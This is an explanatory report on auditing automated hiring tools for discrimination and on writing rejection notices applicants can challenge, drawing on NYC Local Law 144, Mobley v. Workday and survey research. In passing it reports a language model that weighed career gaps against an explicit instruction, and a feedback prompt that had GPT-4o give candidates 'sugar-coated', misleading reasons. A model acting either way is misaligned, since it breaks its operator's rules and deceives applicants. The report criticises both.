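z = (0.20 − 0.12) ÷ √[0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.2

If sex and selection were unrelated, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. Statisticians usually call a z-score above 1.96 significant. The size of the disparity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.38 to 0.96.

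Employers should calculate both measures because they can disagree. If the formula shortlisted five of 25 men and three of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the z-score would be only 0.8, so chance could easily explain the difference. If it shortlisted 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.90 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the z-score would be 3.6, which chance almost never produces.

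### Which differences an employer can adjust for

The employer might reply that the men were better qualified. It could check this by grouping the 400 applicants by something that affects their scores, such as whether they have a career gap of more than six months. The figures below are invented and exaggerate the difference between men and women to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
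|---|---|---|
| No long gap | 36 of 150 (24%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Long gap | 4 of 50 (8%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Everyone | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Men and women with similar careers do equally well. The overall difference arises because three-quarters of the women have a long gap, compared with a quarter of the men.

These figures would be a good defence if the table separated people by whether they had a diploma the job requires. But career gaps are how women come to be at a disadvantage, so here the figures are a defence only once the employer shows that gaps matter in this job. Because the arithmetic is the same in both cases, deciding what to adjust for requires evidence about the work.

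Comparing broad groups can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 white men, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 Black women apply for another job, and the software shortlists 12 of the Black women and 20 people from each of the other groups. The ratio is 0.80 for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.60. Dividing applicants more finely makes each group smaller, however, and the z-score for this last comparison is only 1.5. The employer would need to combine results from similar vacancies before it could rule out chance.

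### New York's publication rule

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

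Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published our example's 0.60 could keep using the formula under that law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool qualifies, so two companies could use the same product and only the one that admits to giving the score the most weight would need an audit.

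In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a jobseeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

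### What the published audits measured

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This could mean that most tools treat groups similarly, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine for withholding an audit, which was about $547,500 a year.

Gerchick and colleagues later examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

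The audits also had more basic problems. Auditors can combine data from several employers, so a company can publish ratios based on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real results, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also let auditors leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the omission.

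For tools that score people, the rules require auditors to count how many in each group scored above the median, regardless of the employer's pass mark. Suppose 104 of the 200 men and 96 of the 200 women in our example scored above the median. An auditor treating the formula as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.92, although the ratio for actual shortlisting was 0.60.

Missing data added to the uncertainty, because 83% of the audits included applicants whose sex or race was unknown. If another 50 women had applied to our employer without stating their sex and the formula had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 24 ÷ 250 = 9.6% and their impact ratio 0.48. If the formula had shortlisted all 50, the women's rate would be 29.6%, well above the men's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, on extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios they could check might really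 have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

Better rules could fix some of these faults, but auditors also need access to the data. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), cited by Gerchick and colleagues, reports interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting that access.

### How the city enforced the law

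New York's consumer and worker protection department enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her is unlikely to complain. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that her agency had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and got no new resources when the law passed.

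In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

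Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and use more technical help. But, citing limited resources, it refused to investigate why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells the bias audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that seven council members had sponsored a bill to create an AI watchdog for the city.

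New York's experience is weak evidence against using impact ratios, because the city rarely checked whether employers had calculated them properly. It is stronger evidence against letting employers decide whether they have to publish them.

### What applicants have learned in *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more than a public notice contains. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in 2023, Derek Mobley and other jobseekers allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. They rely on *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without enough justification. European and British law have a similar concept, indirect discrimination.

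Workday sells software and doesn't employ the people its customers hire. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the judge still let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

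More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request to sue as wider classes over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which show how much the applicants still don't know.

The applicants do know which features they are challenging. One compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features with different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. According to the filings, 112 employers had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 had enabled none.

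However, people can belong to the age group only if Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled the features. Workday says this casts doubt on the claims, but it also means that people can't tell from a rejection whether AI played any part. If the employers had told applicants which features scored them, as the jobseekers suing Eightfold want that company to do, many could have found out whether AI had assessed them.

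The applicants can't easily calculate an impact ratio either. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The judge has not yet ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Federal agencies turn against disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing its guidance on AI and hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted that guidance. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

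The Justice Department went further in June 2026, issuing a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion would change the traditional test, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Under that test, a rejected applicant must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

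The Justice Department would presume that selection practices are related to the job and require employers to show only that the practices are rational, convenient or helpful. Applicants would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and any alternative they proposed would have to work equally well for the employer. An employer could then probably defend the career-gap penalty by saying that skills fade, without showing that people with gaps had done the job worse.

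The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and Congress hasn't changed the statute. Disparate impact claims therefore remain available under federal and state law, as Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* points out. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts that private lawsuits and state agencies will replace some federal enforcement.

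The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the agency expected to finish the withdrawal in November, with the change taking effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was still under White House review. Employers should check whether the withdrawal is final, but they can calculate the ratio either way.

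The data for these tests may become harder to find. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics. Those reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, but they gave regulators a reason to look more closely at a company. New York City's audit rules, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), take their race and sex categories from the federal report, so the city may need to define its own.

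Several states are moving the other way. Colorado will require companies to keep reporting demographic data, in the format the federal government used in March 2026. Illinois bans AI tools that have a discriminatory effect and bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers in Connecticut won't be able to defend a discrimination claim by blaming an automated tool, but courts can consider evidence of bias testing. That gives employers a reason to test even though the state doesn't require audits.

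### Whether outcome tests could replace explanations

If explanations can be accurate and still miss discrimination, regulators could focus on outcomes instead. An impact ratio works for a black-box model as well as for a formula, needs no baseline or stated rationale, and can reveal the effect of a proxy that nobody thought to test. A similar argument holds that doctors should judge a treatment by whether it works, even if nobody can explain how.

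But an applicant can't learn from a ratio why the employer rejected her. If the formula had shortlisted women at the men's rate, 40 women would have got through instead of 24. The employer rejected 176 women, and the ratio doesn't identify which of them would have had the 16 extra places. It also can't be used to detect a misread date, because software that misreads men's and women's CVs equally often could have a perfect ratio of 1.

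An employer could raise the ratio to 1 by shortlisting 16 more women at random, but that would not improve its criteria, and choosing people by sex would probably itself be illegal.

A better response is to use the ratio to decide what to investigate. The employer could rescore all 400 people without the career-gap penalty. Suppose this raises the pass rate among people with long gaps from 8% to 16%, for both men and women, and changes nothing for everyone else. The formula would then shortlist 44 men and 36 women. The impact ratio would rise to 0.82 and the z-score would fall to 1.0, so the penalty accounts for much of the original disparity. The shortlist would also grow from 64 people to 80, so an employer with time to interview only 64 would have to raise the pass mark and calculate the ratio again.

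The employer should then check whether the penalty helps predict who does the job well. If it doesn't, the employer should drop it and reconsider the people it rejected. Without the penalty, the applicant would score 68, still below 70, so she would need an explanation of her own score to understand why removing an unfair rule hadn't changed her result.

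## Writing the rejection notice and answering a challenge

Many rejected applicants receive something like this:

> Thank you for applying. We have decided not to take your application further because you did not meet our internal standards. We wish you success in your search.

An employer could send this notice to anyone it turned down for any job. If software gave the applicant a score of 63 and rejected her before anyone read her application, "after careful consideration" is also untrue. She can't tell what counted against her, whether the software misread her CV, or whether anyone would look again if she asked.

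Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed 141 people who had applied for jobs through an Australian website. Only 29% said the employer had explained a rejection. When they could choose only one kind of information, 39% wanted to know how their profile would need to change, 26% wanted the main factors that separated applicants, and 24% wanted to know what the successful applicants were like. Thirteen people asked, in their own words, for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". Nearly 13,000 people received the invitation, so those who answered may have felt unusually strongly about the subject.

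### A notice she can use

An employer that uses the points formula could send this instead:

> We have not shortlisted you for this job. Software gave your application a score of 63 and rejected it automatically because it needed 70. Nobody on our staff had read it. The average applicant scored 71. Compared with that applicant, you lost 3 points for your career gap (10 months against 4), 3 for experience (4 years against 5) and 2 for your test mark (60 against 65). You would have passed with a test mark of 78, or with all ten of the skills in the advert instead of six. With no career gap you would have scored 68, which is still too low. These figures apply to this vacancy, and we may score other jobs differently. Your test mark comes from our online test. Everything else comes from your CV, in which the software found no job from February to November 2024. You can write to [name and contact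 details] by [date] if we have recorded something wrongly, if the score leaves out something important, or if you think we shouldn't count career gaps. This person will read your application and can change the decision. We will keep a place open for you until you have an answer. You don't have to tell us why you were out of work.

The notice opens by stating who made the decision, because the applicant's rights to an explanation and a human review often depend on that. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a campaign group's list of demands, asks companies to label each decision about a worker as automated, supported by an algorithm or neither. If people took part, the company should also state who did what, when, and on what information.

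The applicant needs the score and the pass mark to judge whether a challenge is worth making. The reasons include figures because a category alone gives her nothing to investigate. *Contestability* gives the example of an employer that says only that it considered "employment information". If the employer instead says that it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion.

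The notice gives the score she would have had without the gap so that she doesn't assume the gap alone kept her out. To help her plan, it also gives the test mark and the skills.

The dates let her catch mistakes. Few people could say offhand whether they have been out of work for ten months in total, but she will know whether she had a job in June 2024. The last paragraph gives her a way to act on this information. As an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) put it, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The final sentence protects her privacy, since the reason for a gap may be an illness or a pregnancy that she would rather not disclose.

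The notice can link to some information instead of including it. Privacy International also recommends telling workers what share of others fell into the same scoring category. That would help someone who suspects a fault in the software. But when Olckers and colleagues asked people what one thing they most wanted to know, only 11% chose an applicant's ranking, the numbers at each stage or confirmation that someone had got the job.

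### When a language model did the scoring

The employer can't list points gained and lost if a language model scored the application. It can report what it tested. In the invented tests described earlier, the model gave her career gap weight even though the employer had told it not to, so a recruiter had to assess her afresh. An honest notice could read:

> We have not shortlisted you for this job. A language model scored your application first, and the pass mark was 70. We ran your application 20 times. It scored 63 on average and passed 3 times. We can't fully explain those scores. To learn more, we changed one thing at a time and ran each version 20 times. With seven years of experience instead of four, it passed 12 times. With no career gap, it passed 13 times. A higher test mark and a different layout made little difference. Other parts of your application that we haven't tested may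 also have affected the score. We had told the model to ignore career gaps, so we set its score aside. A recruiter then read your application without seeing the score and decided not to shortlist you. Everyone on the shortlist has at least six years of relevant experience, and you have four.

The same details about data and review would follow. This notice separates the model's behaviour from the recruiter's reason, so the candidate can challenge either. The employer also admits a fault, which its lawyers may dislike. But if the employer had let the model's rejection stand, it would have broken its own rule, and vaguer wording would only have hidden that.

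Privacy International accepts that some AI systems use factors that nobody can describe in ordinary terms. It asks companies to say so, and to explain how they built the tool and how they check it for bias. An employer can put this information on a web page, since it is the same for every applicant.

A language model can safely put the checked reasons for a rejection into friendlier words, but it shouldn't choose the reasons or soften them until they are false. In *Zara*, Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari (2025) describe how their employer, the recruitment company micro1, uses GPT-4o to write feedback for people who do badly in its AI-led interviews. The prompt asks for "sugar-coated" language and tells the model to assume that candidates always have the experience in question. Someone who did badly because they had never used a tool could therefore be told that they should have explained their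 use of it better. The prompt also forbids feedback on communication and soft skills, although the interviews assess interpersonal skills, so candidates who fell short on those would not learn it from the feedback.

### How applicants react to explanations

Employers that use software start at a disadvantage. Moritz and Pomrehn's *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. Explanations help somewhat. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions*, a 2009 meta-analysis of 26 samples, found that explanations improved applicants' views of fairness and of the employer, with a larger effect on fairness in real settings than in laboratories.

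*Rejected by an AI?* (2025) tested rejection letters on 921 Austrians, who imagined applying for a marketing job and having an unpleasant interview with either an AI system or a human recruiter. Some letters explained that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fairness of the AI's decision at 1.86 without the explanation and 2.18 with it, the same rating they gave the human recruiter's decision without an explanation. Even the best-rated letter scored below the midpoint of 3 on every measure, so a good notice is unlikely to make people happy about a rejection.

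The kind of information matters too. In *Spare me the details* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021), 124 German students watched a video of an automated interview. They reacted better to being told why the employer used the method than to being told how it worked, and technical details could make their reactions worse. This is a reason to keep such details off the first page, but not to withhold them from people who ask.

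People also value being able to challenge a decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about a bank that had refused a fictional customer a loan. An explanation improved their ratings of the information the customer received, and a right to contest the refusal improved their ratings of the process. But even with that right, the average rating of whether the customer had a voice stayed negative (−0.81 or −0.65, depending on the kind of appeal, on a scale from −3 to 3). Giving rejected applicants an address for complaints may therefore not be enough unless they believe someone will listen.

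In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American jobseekers choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. People were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an explanation, 16 points more likely if it offered human review after a rejection, and 27 points more likely if a person made the final decision. They valued review no more when a system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%. The choices were hypothetical, and participants weren't told how good the explanation or the review would be. Still, the results suggest that an employer can't make up for removing an appeal by buying a more accurate tool.

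Explanations can also make people think worse of a decision, sometimes rightly. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people thought a hiring decision was more unfair when the explanation revealed discrimination than when there was no explanation. An employer that judged its notices by how fair applicants thought the decisions were would drop a notice that accurately disclosed discrimination.

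The opposite reaction is more worrying. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. In half of the scenarios, the algorithm used the applicant's sex, and the details were those of a woman it would have accepted if she had been a man. Some participants got no explanation, while others got counterfactuals that mentioned the size and length of the loan but not the applicant's sex.

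| Explanation of the sexist refusal | Made a critical comment | Wanted to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Counterfactuals about the loan | 38% | 37% |
| Chart of each factor's importance, including sex | 55% | 66% |

One counterfactual was rather odd, since it told people who had asked for €1,500 that they would have succeeded if they had asked for €3,000 to €4,000. People still objected less than if they had been told nothing. Each scenario had only about 100 participants. The drop in how much people wanted to contest the decision could be due to chance, but the drop in critical comments probably wasn't.

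Counterfactuals are a convenient way to explain a rejection, but Huang and Grote point out that advice on doing better next time assumes the decision was right. So the notice should always name a factor that the applicant might dispute, even when removing that factor alone wouldn't have changed the result.

Employers also can't rely on applicants to notice a problem that a notice reveals. When John-Mathews looked only at explanations that could reveal that a decision used the applicant's sex, 78% of people with higher education wanted to contest the sexist refusal, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. Among people without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. Employers should therefore be suspicious of a new notice that reduces complaints. They can test it as John-Mathews suggests, by showing people a decision with a known fault and counting how many object.

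### Following her challenge through

Suppose the applicant gets the notice for the points formula and replies that she did have a job in 2024. She sends a contract showing that she worked from June to November. Her CV listed the job under "Other work", a section the software had skipped.

The employer corrects the gap from ten months to four, which adds three points. It also has to add half a year of experience, which is worth another 1.5:

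Score = 20 + (3 × 4.5) + (0.4 × 60) + (2 × 6) − (0.5 × 4) = 67.5

Her score is still below 70. If the employer had corrected only the gap, she would have scored 66. Even this correction takes some judgement, because someone has to decide whether the work was relevant enough to count as experience.

The employer might now reply that it has updated her record and the result is the same. That would answer only part of her challenge. It would also leave her with outdated advice, because she now needs a test mark of 67 to pass, not 78. The new notice should still mention her gap, which lowers her score by two points, even though a list of reasons based on comparison with the average applicant would omit it now that her gap is the same length as the average.

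A reviewer then has to look at the judgement as well as the data. If the applicant adds that she spent the other four months on parental leave, the reviewer can read her whole application, including what she did in the contract job, and decide that she deserves an interview despite scoring 67.5. The formula can stay the same, but the reviewer needs the power to overrule the score, and the employer should treat other applicants in similar circumstances the same way.

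She could also argue that career gaps shouldn't count against anyone. The reviewer can't settle that by reading her application more carefully, because it depends on whether people with gaps do this job less well. Huang and Grote say that developers and decision-makers have to answer whether an organisation should use a model at all, while the person affected usually has to find mistakes in a single decision. The career-gap penalty is part of the first question. It would be unreasonable to expect her to prove that gaps don't matter when only the employer has records of how its recruits perform.

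| | Correct the data | Review the judgement | Contest the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the recorded facts true? | Do all the facts about her justify rejecting her? | Should career gaps count at all? |
| Evidence | Her contract | Her whole application and anything she adds | The employer's data on gaps and job performance |
| Who can settle it | Anyone who can correct the record | A reviewer who can overrule the score | Whoever is responsible for the formula |
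| Her score afterwards | 67.5 | Still 67.5, but she may get an interview | 69.5 |
| Who else it affects | People whose CVs the software misread in the same way | People in similar circumstances | Everyone who applied |

An employer without good evidence for the penalty should drop it and rescore everyone. Someone who scored 66 with an eight-month gap would now pass with 70. The applicant herself would have 69.5 and miss by half a point.

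Her leave would still be the reason for the rejection, because four more months in a relevant job would have added a point for experience and taken her to 70.5. So the reviewer should ask whether four months of experience matter in this job, and whether a cut-off chosen mainly to limit the shortlist can justify rejecting her when she missed it by half a point. Refusing her an interview on that basis would be hard to defend.

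Explanations and challenges are much more useful while the job is still open. *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (Wilson, 2026) reports a proposal from the consultant Gleb Tsipursky that employers explain a poor match to candidates and let them respond before making the rejection final. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job adverts that they use AI, but Tsipursky points out that candidates still don't learn what happens when the system misjudges them. Contestability also requires protecting candidates from avoidable harm during a review. Employers could do this with little effort by keeping one interview place open for successful challenges.

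### What this costs with thousands of applicants

With the points formula, software can fill in every notice from figures it already has, so writing 7,000 notices takes little more work than writing one. Some checks for bias can produce explanations just as easily. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that queries the hiring software twice for each decision and reports how many points an applicant lost through stand-ins for characteristics such as race or sex. It can also send a suspicious rejection to a person before it becomes final.

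Language models cost more to explain, at about 100 test runs per applicant. An employer that runs the tests only for people who ask could say so in its first notice:

> We have not yet tested which parts of your application affected the score. If you ask, we will run the test and send you the results.

At micro1, 10.7% of candidates from 4,820 unsuccessful interviews asked for feedback. If the same share of the 7,000 asked, the employer would have to test about 750 applications, using 75,000 runs. If one in five of those people then asked for a review, 150 reviews at 15 minutes each would take about 38 hours, within the 40 hours left over in the earlier staffing plan. More people might ask once a notice gives them something specific to dispute. Where the law requires reasons for every rejection, the employer can't wait for requests.

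Withholding an explanation can also discourage people from reapplying. Just over 40% of the people Olckers and colleagues asked said they wouldn't apply again to an employer that had rejected them without one. Charging for explanations is unlikely to help, because 44% wouldn't pay anything, and some found the idea offensive.

### Records that let someone check the reasons later

A complaint may arrive months after the rejection, when the employer has changed its formula, its pass mark and perhaps its vendor. To reconstruct the reasons, it needs to have kept:

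- the application as she sent it, and the figures the software took from it
- the formula, or the exact model version, instructions, settings and output
- the pass mark, with the name of the person who set it and the reason
- the baseline, which here means the average applicant's figures on the day of the decision
- every test of the reasons, including those that found no effect
- what each person involved read, decided and wrote at the time
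- the notice, her challenge, the reply and any correction.

The baseline is easy to forget. If the employer later recalculated the average gap from a new group of applicants and got two months, her ten-month gap would appear to have lowered her score by four points instead of three, and the original notice would look wrong.

Corrections can also destroy evidence. If the employer overwrites the ten-month gap with four months and updates her experience, the formula gives 67.5, and nobody can tell how she got 63. The employer should keep both sets of figures, with the date of the change and the contract that prompted it.

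With a hosted language model, saving the settings may not be enough to retest a disputed decision, because the vendor can withdraw the version that scored the applicant. The employer should ask the vendor for advance notice and finish testing any disputed decisions before the version is withdrawn. Otherwise the employer will have the old score but no way to find out what affected it.

These files contain a lot of personal information, so the employer should delete them once the legal retention periods and the deadlines for bringing claims have passed. Until then, it can check that the files are complete by asking a colleague who wasn't involved to reproduce the scores and reasons for ten old rejections from the files alone.
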